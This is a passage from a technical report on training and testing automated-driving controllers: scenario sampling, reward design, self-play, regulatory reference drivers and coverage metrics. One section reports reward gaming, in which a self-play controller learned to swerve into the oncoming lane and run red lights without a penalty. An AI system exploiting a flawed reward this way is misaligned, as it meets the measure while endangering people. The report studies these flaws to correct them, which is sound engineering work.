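| A tenth, with a gradual shift to harder segments | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80% |

These rates are for an ordinary mix of test segments, and "all failures" includes leaving the planned route. A controller trained on all the data had a failure rate of 3.33%, no better than the one trained on a random tenth, so the extra ordinary driving brought no measurable improvement.

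The controller trained only on the hardest tenth did much better on hard segments than the one trained on a random draw, but no better on easy ones, and often worse. In particular, it left the road or its route more often, because it had seen too little simple driving. The gradual schedule avoided most of this problem by starting with equal weights for all ten groups. Its overall lead over training on only the hardest tenth was small compared with the variation between training runs.

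When Lu and colleagues trained the combined method on the hardest tenth of their data instead of all of it, the failure rate on the hardest 1% of test segments fell from 3.7% to 2.6%. But in the ordinary mix, the controller drove only 88% of the human driver's distance, down from 95%, although the 95% figure varied a lot between runs. A controller trained mostly on near-collisions may become too cautious for a quiet street.

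In principle, the program can draw hard scenarios often and still aim for good average performance on the road. It multiplies the loss for each scenario by p/q, where p is the natural share of the data that the scenario's group makes up and q is the group's share of the draws. A group that makes up 10% of the data and 75% of the draws gets a weight of about 0.13.

Bronstein and colleagues tried this with a sampler that chose the hardest group at least 75% of the time. The collision rate was 1.06% without the correction, among the lowest in the study, and 1.99% with the full correction, worse than with a plain random draw. The full correction likely did worse because the few easy segments left in each batch had very large weights, which made the updates erratic. The weighted draw helped because it gave hard scenarios more importance than their frequency on the road would justify.

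The choice of weights is therefore partly a judgement about which failures matter most. Generated scenarios have no natural frequency, so someone has to choose their share of the draws. A difficulty model doesn't remove the need for judgement. This one was trained on the failures of older software, so it could give a low score to a scenario that is hard only for a learned controller.

### Errors in the reward

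A badly written reward can produce a controller that drives badly, even when the scenarios are well chosen. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. It studied ten in detail, and nine of those gave enough information to calculate the total reward for a whole trip.

Knox and colleagues first tested nine reward functions on what should be an easy comparison, between a car that stays parked and one that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine scored the crashed car higher, because it had collected points for progress and the penalty for the crash was too small to cancel them.

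They then asked how often a car could crash before its reward fell below that of a parked car. If p is the share of trips completed without a crash, the break-even point is where

```
G(parked) = p × G(arrived) + (1 – p) × G(crashed)
```

and G is the total reward for a trip. Take a reward of 1 for arriving, –0.75 for a crash that ends the trip halfway and 0 for staying parked. The equation gives p = 0.43, so a controller that crashed on more than half its trips could still outscore a parked car. On ten-kilometre trips, that is one crash every 12.5 km. To set the break-even point at one crash in 100,000 trips, the designer would need a penalty of about 100,000 points.

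Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety does not apply, but the other eight were for road driving.

The example uses the penalties of 0.75 that Cornelisse and colleagues chose four years later. Their vehicles continue after a collision, so one that hits another vehicle once and still reaches its goal earns 0.25 points, more than for standing still. A vehicle that reaches its goal without a collision earns 1 point, which is nearly always the result under the trained policy. The low penalty matters when a vehicle can reach its goal in time only by risking a collision, and Cornelisse and colleagues found more collisions in scenarios with distant goals.

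A fixed low crash penalty helps at the start of training but leaves the finished controller with the wrong priorities. With a large penalty, such as 100,000 points, an untrained controller that crashes constantly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty to its proper value as the driving improves.

Many designers also reward habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues found this practice, known as reward shaping, in 13 of the 19 papers. One paper penalised lane changes, which could discourage a controller from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the controller drove acceptably. This can leave undetected a flaw that matters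 only in scenarios nobody tried. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes research from 2021 and earlier, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little attention to reward design.

Sisask and colleagues' controller shows how such a flaw can survive. Their simulator penalises a car for crossing a line at a red light, but the line covers only the lane entering the junction. The controller learned to swing into the oncoming lane, go around the line and drive through the junction on red without a penalty. The researchers found this manoeuvre in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they checked by hand.

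Most of the other red-light violations occurred because training and testing defined running a red light differently. In training, the car was allowed to continue if it had crossed the line before the light turned red. CARLA, the simulator used for testing, also counts a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction.

Another problem was that the map stored stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line. Because give-way signs are much more common in Tartu, the researchers deliberately did not reward the controller for stopping, and in CARLA it usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. This shows how a missing distinction in the labels can affect the reward and, in turn, the driving.

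### Self-play from 2025 to 2026

With a simple reward and enough scenarios, self-play can still do very well on the task it trains for. Cornelisse and colleagues tested their policy on 10,000 held-out scenarios. On average, 99.8% of the vehicles in a scenario reached their goal, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. When they trained on 10,000 or more scenarios, they found no significant difference between training and held-out scores.

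These averages include many vehicles that started right next to their goals. Of the other vehicles, 99.4% reached their goals, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. In 896 of the 10,000 scenarios, at least one vehicle collided, left the road or missed its goal. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that this amounts to roughly one crash every 30 minutes, far worse than a human driver. The simulation left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. Roundabouts, which are rare in the data, accounted for 15% of the scenarios with the most collisions.

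Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy without any recorded human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, generates the traffic and simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. The policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, then beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks, including one based on recorded human traffic.

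Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. Sisask and colleagues express this result as more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, and note that it comes from a self-play evaluation. It therefore describes how the policy drives among copies of itself, whereas the other drivers in ordinary traffic have not learned the same habits.

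Other researchers have not easily matched this performance. Sisask and colleagues followed the general approach, but with networks a tenth of the size and a map of one city. Of their controllers, the one that did better in most respects scored 29 out of 100 on one set of CARLA test routes, while Gigaflow scored 93. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, and lost most of its points for running red lights and stop signs and for leaving the road or the route. Because they changed several things at once, we cannot tell from the gap which part of the original method is hard to reproduce.

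In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse and a partly different team then measured how much variety self-play needs. With ten training maps, the policy caused collisions in 42.8% of tests in reactive traffic. The rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000. With 50,000 maps it was 3.8%, which is within the margin of error of the 10,000-map figure, but the total collision rate still fell from 9.0% to 7.6%.

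They also added a little human driving as an anchor for the policy. With 100 maps, 30 minutes of it cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8%, so a small amount of human data can make up for some of the missing variety. Three hours helped less, cutting the rate only to 21.8%.

The controllers in these studies receive the exact positions of the vehicles around them. An end-to-end driving model works from sensor data such as camera images, so it also has to find the other vehicles. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* and *Pictura*, both from the summer of 2026, extend self-play toward such models. Training on images is slower because the simulator has to render each camera's view. For that reason, Sisask and colleagues consider photorealistic simulators less suitable for large-scale reinforcement learning. They plan to keep simple shapes for their own controller and add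 hidden vehicles and detection errors to the simulation, since a car in Tartu will not always detect everything around it.

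## How scenario tests are chosen, run and marked

When training ends, the developers freeze the network's weights and test the controller on held-out scenarios. Many of these are logical scenarios, so a tester must first pick concrete values for the simulator to run. The tester also decides where each test will run and what counts as a pass, preferably before seeing any results.

### Choosing the values

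The simplest method is a grid. The steps in the earlier example gave 600 concrete cut-ins, and running all of them might show that the controller starts to crash at headways below 0.45 seconds when the other car is at least 30 km/h slower. Engineers can use these results to find the controller's limits and check whether a new version has changed them. But the grid gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones, so crashes in 30 of the 600 runs don't mean that the controller crashes in 5% of cut-ins on the road.

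Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, spread 1,880 simulated runs over a range of speeds, times to collision and levels of road friction at a T-junction. Steering around the obstacle avoided a collision in 81% of cases and cut the average impact speed from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone to 9.0 km/h. The results are useful for comparing the two manoeuvres, but the 81% depends on the ranges the researchers chose. They also found an intermediate mode, between stopping and steering clear, in only 1.9% of the possible combinations. A tester with 50 evenly spread runs would expect about one to fall in that region, and could easily miss it.

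To estimate risk on the road, testers draw values at random from the recorded distributions, so common cut-ins come up more often than rare ones. Op den Camp and colleagues combine the frequency of each scenario category with the harm expected when it occurs, then add up the results. The total is an upper limit on the risk, because one stretch of driving can belong to several categories and be counted more than once. But most random draws are easy for the controller. If one cut-in in 10,000 makes it crash, 600 draws have only about a 6% chance of including such a cut-in.

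A search program looks for failures by using the result of each run to choose the next. It might start with the Dutch cut-in, find that the controller stayed nine metres clear, and then keep changing the values to shrink that distance until the cars touch. The engineers then have a specific failure to investigate. However, 40 crashes in 600 runs cannot be used to estimate the crash rate, because the program was looking for crashes. If it finds none, it may have searched the wrong part of the range. It may also find cut-ins so violent that no driver could have avoided the collision.

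The value of a test therefore depends on its purpose, and the test's documentation needs to state it. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), the standard numbered ISO 34505, defines a test case as a set of inputs, steps, platforms and expected results for a particular test objective. It also requires an identifier. For a cut-in, a short version could look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CUTIN-0417, version 2 |
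| Objective | Show that the system avoids preventable cut-in collisions |
| Inputs | Scenario and road files; car under test at 120 km/h, other car at 90 km/h |
| Steps | Start both cars, wait for steady speeds, trigger the lane change, record until the gap stops shrinking |
| Platform | Simulator, then test track |
| Expected result | No contact if the gap is at least 20 m when the other car starts to leave its lane |

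A tester who has more cases than there is time to run has to rank them. ISO describes three measures: exposure (how likely the scenario is), criticality (how dangerous it looks in advance) and complexity. One way to measure criticality is to take a weighted sum of the expected time to collision and the expected speed difference at impact. But ranking by criticality alone would leave out the mild cases that the set also needs.

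### Simulator, test track and public road

Most tests run in simulation. Track tests add real brakes, tyres and sensors, usually with a dummy in place of the other road user. Track time is expensive, so testers can repeat only a small part of the simulated set there. Tests on public roads add unplanned traffic.

*Minimum Critical Test Scenario Set Selection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, reports that testing an anti-lock braking system might once have taken 10 to 15 runs, while some driver assistance functions now need more than 100. For automated vehicles, the researchers collected over 1,000 test runs from regulations, ISO standards and the Euro NCAP consumer tests. The manufacturer fills in a questionnaire about the vehicle and where it will drive. A program then scores how closely each run matches the answers and removes runs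 that nearly duplicate one another.

In real projects, the selection agreed well with the experts' choices and added some relevant tests they had overlooked. Agreement with experts is a modest standard, however, because the researchers describe experts' test plans as often ad hoc. Many of the runs come from tests of driver assistance systems, so the set may not include situations difficult only for a learned controller.

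Simulator results are of little use unless a real car would behave in nearly the same way. Suppose a system starts to brake 0.35 seconds after a cut-in, and the car then slows at 6 m/s² in the simulator. At a closing speed of 8.3 m/s (30 km/h), it needs a gap of about 8.6 metres to avoid a collision. If the real tyres manage only 5 m/s² on a damp track, it needs 9.8 metres. The car would therefore hit a vehicle that cut in nine metres ahead on the track, even though it avoided the collision in the simulator.

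To find such differences, testers can run the same concrete scenarios in the simulator and with the real car, and compare the speed and the gap at every moment. Comparing only the verdicts would miss some differences, since a simulated car that stops five metres short and a real one that stops half a metre short would both pass. Runs close to the limit are the most informative, because a small error there changes the result. The comparison holds only for similar conditions, so close agreement on a dry track is no evidence that the simulator models snow accurately. If the controller works from camera images, testers must also check whether it detects the same objects in simulated images as in real ones.

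Rules for checking the validity of simulations are still at an early stage. The Budapest researchers found few guidelines on using simulation for vehicle approval. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of the simulation software. ISO 34505 treats the validity of the simulation as a separate check after each virtual test.

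### The reference driver in Regulation No. 157

Before marking a run, the tester has to check that the planned event took place. In the scenario file shown earlier, the other car changes lane once the headway falls below 0.65 seconds. If a cautious controller slows down before then, the other car never changes lane. The run ends without a crash, but it shouldn't count as a pass because there was no cut-in. ISO 34505 therefore includes a comparison of the specified test with the executed one.

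If the cut-in did happen and the cars collided, the next step is to decide whether the collision was preventable. UN Regulation No. 157 offers two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver as guidance. The simpler model, in the 2023 text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has fixed delays. It treats the other car as cutting in once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The modelled driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Over the next 0.6 seconds, the braking rises to 0.774 g, or 7.59 m/s².

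At a closing speed of 8.3 m/s, the distance between the cars shrinks as follows:

```
Perceiving the risk     8.3 × 0.40                    =  3.32 m
Delay before braking    8.3 × 0.75                    =  6.23 m
Braking builds up       8.3 × 0.60 – 12.65 × 0.6³/6   =  4.52 m
Full braking            6.02² / (2 × 7.59)            =  2.39 m

Total   16.46 m
```

The figure of 12.65 is the rate at which the braking increases, in m/s³. By the time the brakes reach full force, the closing speed has dropped to 6.02 m/s. The driver therefore needs about 16.5 metres. If the gap is 20 metres when the other car leaves the middle of its lane, the driver avoids hitting that car with 3.5 metres to spare, so the collision is preventable. If the gap is 15 metres, the driver hits the other car while still going about 17 km/h faster than it, and the collision counts as unpreventable.

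The model also requires the time to collision to be below two seconds before the driver brakes. In the 20-metre case, 10.5 metres remain after the two delays. At 8.3 m/s, the cars would collide in 1.3 seconds, so the driver brakes.

The same calculation gives different results for the two versions of the Dutch cut-in from the start of the report. With a speed difference of 20 km/h, the driver needs about 10 metres and has roughly twice that, so a collision would be preventable. With half the gap and twice the speed difference, the driver would need 24 metres and have less than 11, so a collision would not be preventable.

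A system can nevertheless fail by crashing in a case that this driver could not have avoided. The regulation expects that an automated system may sometimes do better than a human, and it has a separate rule for cut-ins. When the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, the system must avoid the collision if the time to collision is more than

```
closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s
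```

The rule applies if the other car holds its lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At 8.3 m/s, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of about 8.6 metres. If the other car in the 15-metre case moves sideways at 1.5 m/s, and the lane and car widths are the same as before, the gap is 10.7 metres when its tyre reaches that point. This is more than the limit, so the system must avoid a collision that the fixed-delay driver could not.

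The regulation's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes in proportion to the danger, gently when the gap is shorter than a cautious driver would like and at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is near. It has no 0.4-second perception time and, for cut-ins, no 0.375-metre threshold. Even if it started to react only when the other car was 0.375 metres off-centre, it would need about 14 metres at full braking, so the 15-metre cut-in would count as preventable. The verdict can therefore depend on which model the tester uses.

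In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested how well the models represent real drivers. They used 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers. In each case, another car cut in and the driver braked in time. They rebuilt the movements of both cars from the video and radar data. They then removed the driver's braking, kept the car at constant speed from that point, and let each model take over in simulation.

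The fixed-delay driver generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases, while the Fuzzy Safety Model generally braked much earlier. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the fixed-delay model does not behave like a competent and careful driver, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model seems overly careful, possibly because it reacts too strongly to small sideways movements. The formulas in the regulation fit that explanation. They require a car at 120 km/h to brake lightly, at almost 2 m/s², when a car at 90 km/h drifts slowly sideways 100 metres ahead.

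The three crashes should be interpreted with some caution, because in a near-crash the driver, by definition, avoided crashing. Drivers who reacted as slowly as the model may have crashed and dropped out of the sample. The researchers also left out cases in which the driver steered away, since neither model can steer. Still, the difference matters for approval, because the tester will excuse crashes that a careful person would have avoided if the reference driver brakes too late. If it brakes too early, a system can fail for a crash that most careful drivers would also have had.

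### MUSICC's pass and fail rules

MUSICC, the British scenario catalogue, took a different approach. In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Myers and Saigol (2020) argue against judging highly automated vehicles by a reference driver, because the regulator would have to build its own driving algorithm and show that it was sound. Developers might also have to copy how the reference makes decisions if a system may never do worse than the reference in any scenario.

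Olleja and colleagues found that neither of the models in Regulation No. 157 matched the real drivers well, which supports the first objection. The second objection is weaker for this regulation, which uses its models for only three kinds of event: cut-ins, sudden braking by the car ahead, and cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary one. The models determine which collisions a system should avoid, but the system doesn't have to brake as the models do. A reference driver for a whole city would be much harder to write.

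Myers and Saigol instead propose five criteria. Some are strict rules, and others produce a severity score that testers add up over many runs:

| What the system should do | How the run is marked |
|---|---|
| Never cause a collision | Any collision is a fail if the other road users behaved reasonably |
| Allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | Score by the severity of the collision |
| Obey traffic rules | A breach is a fail if others behaved reasonably; otherwise a score |
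| Leave reasonable safety margins | Score, always lower than for a collision |
| Be considerate to other road users | Score |

One breach of a strict rule fails the whole system, because it points to a flaw in the design. The scores allow small departures from driving norms. After a cut-in, for example, a system may avoid braking hard by briefly following the other car a little too closely. A rule that banned every short gap would penalise this sensible choice.

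The regulator turns the scores into a verdict by setting a tolerable rate for each level of severity. Dividing that rate by how often the scenario occurs gives the acceptable share of runs with that outcome. With one cut-in every 17 km, a car averaging 105 km/h meets about six per hour. If the regulator tolerates one short gap of a given severity per 1,000 hours of driving, such a gap can occur in at most one of every 6,000 simulated cut-ins. Each limit also includes all worse outcomes, so a system cannot meet the limit on short gaps by crashing instead.

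The calculation works only if the simulated cut-ins are as varied as real ones and occur in the same proportions. Testers can run more cut-ins than drives on an empty road, but within the cut-ins they have to draw each value as often as it occurs in real traffic. Using a batch of failures found by a search program would make the system look far worse than it is. For very rare outcomes, such as fatal crashes, even millions of runs may not show whether the rate is acceptable.

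A person could not mark that many runs by hand, so MUSICC stores the rules with each scenario as short programs. Myers and Saigol tested the idea with the CARLA simulator, which writes positions and speeds to a log for the programs to read. If the regulator changes a rule, testers can mark the old logs again without repeating the runs, provided the logs contain the necessary data. But the rules were unfinished. For example, Myers and Saigol had not settled when there is enough room to overtake a cyclist. In 2020 they knew of no real test that had used MUSICC.

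### Driving badly without a collision

A test marked only on collisions will pass a car that other people find rude or baffling. The self-play controller from Tartu often gave way on the main road to a car that should have waited, yet it would pass all of its staged encounters by this standard. On a real road, a driver behind the car might not expect it to slow down, and the driver on the side road might not know whether to go.

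Regulation No. 157 requires the system to aim for stable movement within its lane so that it does not confuse other road users. After a cut-in, it must restore its following distance without harsh braking, except in an emergency, so as not to disrupt the traffic behind. The paragraphs that contain these duties don't say how many m/s² count as harsh or how a tester would measure confusion. A tester therefore has to judge whether the car drove smoothly enough, but can calculate whether a collision in a 20-metre cut-in was preventable.

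MUSICC scores inconsiderate driving separately. Someone still has to decide how bad each example is, which isn't always obvious. Myers and Saigol describe a car that brakes gently for something people cannot see yet. This may puzzle the driver behind, but it can keep traffic flowing more smoothly. They would accept such behaviour occasionally and count it against the system if it happened too often.

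The simulator must also show how the controller affects other traffic. Replayed traffic cannot show this because it does not react to the controller. With reactive traffic, the tester can measure how hard the driver behind had to brake, but if a copy of the controller drives that car, it may brake less than a confused person would.

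## Measuring how much of the operating domain a scenario set covers

A manufacturer might report that its tests cover 95% of the operating domain. The figure could mean that 95% of the listed conditions appear in at least one test, that 95% of possible pairs of conditions do, or that 95% of recorded driving time fits a known scenario category. The same set of scenarios can score 100% on one measure and almost zero on another, so a coverage figure means little without its definition.

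A useful measure of coverage should give a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) adopts these requirements from earlier work on testing robots. The requirements rule out kilometres driven and scenarios run, because neither has an upper limit, and the number of failures found, because nobody knows the total.

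### Conditions and their combinations

The simplest measure is the share of listed conditions that appear in at least one scenario. If the operating domain lists four kinds of weather, three of light and three of road, a set that contains nine of these ten conditions covers 90%. But if all the rainy scenarios take place in daylight, the set has no test in rain at night.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp check each label within each scenario category, and they can ask for more than one example:

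```
coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of labels × number of categories)
```

N is the number of scenarios in a category that carry a certain label, n is the number wanted, and the sum runs over every pairing of a label with a category. Take a small database with these counts:

| Category | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 25 | 4 |
| Cut-out | 10 | 0 |

With n = 10, the 15 surplus cut-ins in rain add nothing. The sum is 10 + 4 + 10 + 0 = 24 out of a possible 40, so coverage is 60%. With n = 1, it is 75%.

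The researchers applied this measure to highD, a public collection of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as the car under test and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. With 18 labels and n = 10, coverage was 100%. Based on their published counts, coverage is about 97% for n = 100, with nearly all the gaps in the two rarest categories. For example, in 2,156 scenarios the car under test changed lane with a vehicle behind it in the next lane, but another vehicle moved to the right in only 12 of them.

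All 18 labels describe the type, position, speed or movement of the surrounding vehicles, so the 100% coverage is no evidence that the recordings include rain, darkness or different road layouts. Adding labels for these would make the measure more informative, but 100% would not always be a sensible target, because some combinations, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road, hardly ever occur.

A controller may also fail only when several conditions coincide. Ten attributes (weather, light, road type and so on) with four possible values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations, which is too many to test. Covering every combination of values for any two attributes takes far fewer tests. The ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. Each test covers 45 of these, so 16 tests might be enough in theory. In practice, a good tool can cover them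 all in a few dozen tests at most.

Thirty well-chosen tests can thus cover 100% of the pairs and only 0.003% of the full combinations. This approach, combinatorial testing, comes from ordinary software, where many faults depend on one or two settings. Covering every pair is less reassuring if a controller fails only when low sun, a wet road and a white lorry occur together. There are 7,680 triples of values, and thirty tests contain at most 3,600 of them, so the set is more likely than not to miss any particular one. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, report that developers usually assess conditions one at a time or in combinations of two or three.

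### Ranges of values

A database may contain only part of the range of speeds and gaps that a label such as "cut-in" covers. A tester can check this by dividing the range into cells and counting how many contain at least one recording. The logical cut-in described earlier gave a grid of 600 points. If each point is the centre of a cell and 450 cells contain a recording, coverage is 75%.

The result depends heavily on cell size. With steps a quarter as wide, the same ranges give 73,593 cells, and the same 6,316 European cut-ins could fill at most 9% of them. A tester who reports this kind of coverage therefore also has to report the cell size.

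An earlier method by de Gelder and others (2019) uses the recordings to estimate how often each value occurs, as a smooth curve rather than in cells. It then estimates how far that curve may still be from the true one. More recordings reduce the error but never bring it to zero, so this measure has no point that counts as full coverage.

For approval, the question is often whether the tests reach far enough into the extremes. In their account of StreetWise, de Gelder and colleagues define the "reasonably foreseeable" range of a parameter by how rarely real traffic falls outside it:

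```
occurrences per hour × share of occurrences outside the range = threshold per hour
```

At six cut-ins per hour and a threshold of one per 1,000 hours, the range must include all but one in 6,000 cut-ins. Only about one of the 6,316 recorded cut-ins would fall outside it, so one or two unusual drivers could determine where the range ends. De Gelder and colleagues therefore also propose extreme value theory, which fits a curve to only the most extreme recordings and extends it beyond them. This extension is a guess that the pattern continues, but a better guess than ending the range at the shortest recorded headway.

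### Recorded driving that fits no category

TNO's check that every moment of a recording belongs to at least one scenario can also show whether scenario categories are missing. In the highD recordings, the ten categories covered about 75% of the time. During the rest, either there was no other vehicle nearby or no other vehicle did anything that matched a category. Coverage rose to 100% when de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp considered an eleventh category, "no leading vehicle".

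The gap was harmless in this case, and the check had worked as intended. But they point out that two very broad categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would also give 100%. The figure can therefore reach 100% even when the categories are too vague to be useful for testing.

A stricter check measures the share of nearby road users that play a main part in some scenario. If three vehicles come close to the car under test and two of them play a main part, coverage is 67%. In highD, this measure reached 100% only for vehicles directly ahead in the same lane and within 10 metres. It fell substantially when the researchers included vehicles in other lanes or behind the car. Vehicles two lanes away did not play a main part in any scenario category, although such a vehicle may be about to move into the same gap as the car under test.

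Detection errors distort both checks. If the software reports cut-ins that never happened, more of the time and more of the vehicles appear to belong to a category. A high score may therefore come from false detections as well as from good categories.

### Categories that nobody has recorded yet

Some kinds of event are missing because they have not yet occurred in front of a recording car. In 2019, Hauer and colleagues treated this as a problem of drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a scenario and its colour is the category. If a category makes up a share p of all scenarios, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 – p)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95% probability, this chance must be no more than 5%:

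```
(1 – p)^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 – p) ≈ 3 / p
```

For a category with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956 scenarios. If the category is a rare type of cut-in and cars meet one cut-in every 17 km, collecting about 30,000 cut-ins takes about 510,000 km of driving. Hauer and colleagues also required every known category to appear. The number of scenarios needed for that has no simple formula, so they simulated the draws. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* that the result for 15 artificial categories and one new one was 29,996.

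The argument applies to one new category at a time. Suppose there are 100 unknown categories, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, so that together they make up 1% of traffic. After 30,000 scenarios, we would expect about five to be missing, and the chance of having seen all 100 is below 1%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 76,000 scenarios.

Nobody knows how many unknown categories there are, but it is possible to estimate their combined frequency. This is the missing mass, the probability that the next scenario belongs to a category absent from the database. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

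```
missing mass ≈ categories seen exactly once / scenarios collected
```

If 23 categories appear exactly once in 10,000 scenarios, the missing mass is about 23 / 10,000 = 0.0023, so roughly one in 435 new scenarios would belong to a category not yet in the database. This estimate treats a scenario removed at random from the database as a stand-in for the next one encountered on the road. The probability that the removed scenario was the only one in its category is 0.0023. The count of 23 is partly due to chance, and a count of 15 or 30 would have given an estimate of 0.0015 or 0.0030.

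Both calculations assume that the scenarios are independent draws from the traffic in which the system will operate. Recordings often violate this assumption. A hundred cut-ins from one traffic jam resemble each other, so they contain less information than a hundred from different days. If all the recordings date from summer, neither calculation can show that snow is missing. The results don't describe traffic at all if experts or search programs filled the database.

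Each scenario must also belong to exactly one category, with the correct label. StreetWise allows a scenario to belong to several categories, so an analyst would first have to define categories that don't overlap. A labelling error can make a common cut-in look like the only example of something new, or hide a new event among the common ones.

The choice of categories affects the estimate too. If a technician merges the 23 categories that occurred once into larger ones, the estimated missing mass drops to zero, although the traffic is as varied as before. Anyone who reports an estimate of 0.0023 therefore has to list the categories as well. Even with that list, the estimate does not measure how dangerous the missing events are. The next part of the report discusses how far a developer can use it to limit the risk of an accident.

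### Software that sorts the scenarios

Because the categories matter so much, several researchers have tried to choose them less arbitrarily. Roßberg and colleagues trained a neural network to derive categories from three-second scenarios of motorway traffic in highD, each containing the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. The network compressed each scenario into one of a fixed number of typical patterns, then reconstructed the vehicles' movements from that pattern alone. Reconstruction error stays low only if similar scenarios share a pattern, so each pattern serves as a category.

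They did this with 64, 128 and 256 patterns, though the last network used only 253 of its 256. They then added a hypothetical new category to each set and simulated drawing from the urn. The table shows how many scenarios they needed to see every category at least once with 95% probability.

| Categories | New category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
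| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The networks were trained on 9,841 scenarios. According to the first column, that is more than enough for 64 categories but less than a third of what 128 categories require. The same recordings can therefore count as complete or incomplete, depending on how many categories the researchers chose in advance. A finer division creates rare categories, whose scenarios take longer to collect, while too coarse a division groups dissimilar scenarios together. Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable way to find the right number of categories.

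There are two reasons to treat the exact values with some caution. Three of them are slightly below the minimum that the formula gives for the new category alone, because the researchers could run only a limited number of simulations. The researchers also balanced the data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, which is far from true on a motorway. The category frequencies, and therefore the numbers in the table, do not describe real traffic.

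The experiment also did not test whether the network can discover a new category. The new category existed only as a probability in the simulation. The trained network assigns an unfamiliar scenario to the nearest existing pattern. An analyst could look for scenarios that fit their pattern badly, but this would also turn up many ordinary ones, because the reconstruction error was more than ten times as high on test scenarios as on training scenarios. A better experiment would exclude all cut-outs from the training data and check whether the network flags them later.

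Mühlenstädt and Bause represented each traffic scene as a graph, in which the points are road users and the lines between them show who is following, beside or facing whom. They defined 18 patterns by hand, such as a cut-out at a junction, and used a program to search larger scenes for them. With this method, they can compare simulated traffic with real traffic even when the number of vehicles varies. They used 17,000 recorded scenes from six American cities and 2,050 from the CARLA simulator.

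The 18 patterns accounted for 62% of the road users. The cut-out at a junction appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, so a developer who tested only in this simulated traffic would hardly test it. One vehicle following another was more common in the simulator, at 42.3% against 31.8%. The simulator also had gaps within patterns that occurred in both. When a car had one vehicle ahead and another beside it, the vehicle beside it rarely drove at 12 to 15 m/s in the simulator but often did on real roads. The paper also reports large gaps for pairs of patterns, but some of the patterns in those pairs, such as overtaking and merging, aren't among the 18, so these figures are hard to interpret.

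To rely less on hand-made patterns, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a network to convert each scene into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes have similar numbers. A recorded scene with no simulated scene nearby would then indicate a gap without anyone having to define it first. This is promising, but the evidence consists of plots and examples, with no coverage figure. The network is also trained to treat two slightly altered copies of a scene as the same, sometimes with a relation between two vehicles missing. If a controller fails because of that relation, the network may place the dangerous scene next to a harmless one.

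The main problem in sorting scenarios into known categories is cost. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used 68 types of conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path, from SHRP2, an American study of everyday driving. A largely automatic tool labelled 10,000 scenes from the vehicles of Nuro, a self-driving company. The researchers trained a large vision-language model on most of these labels and used it to label 80,000 more scenes. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, on those 80,000 scenes to predict the labels from data the car's software had already computed.

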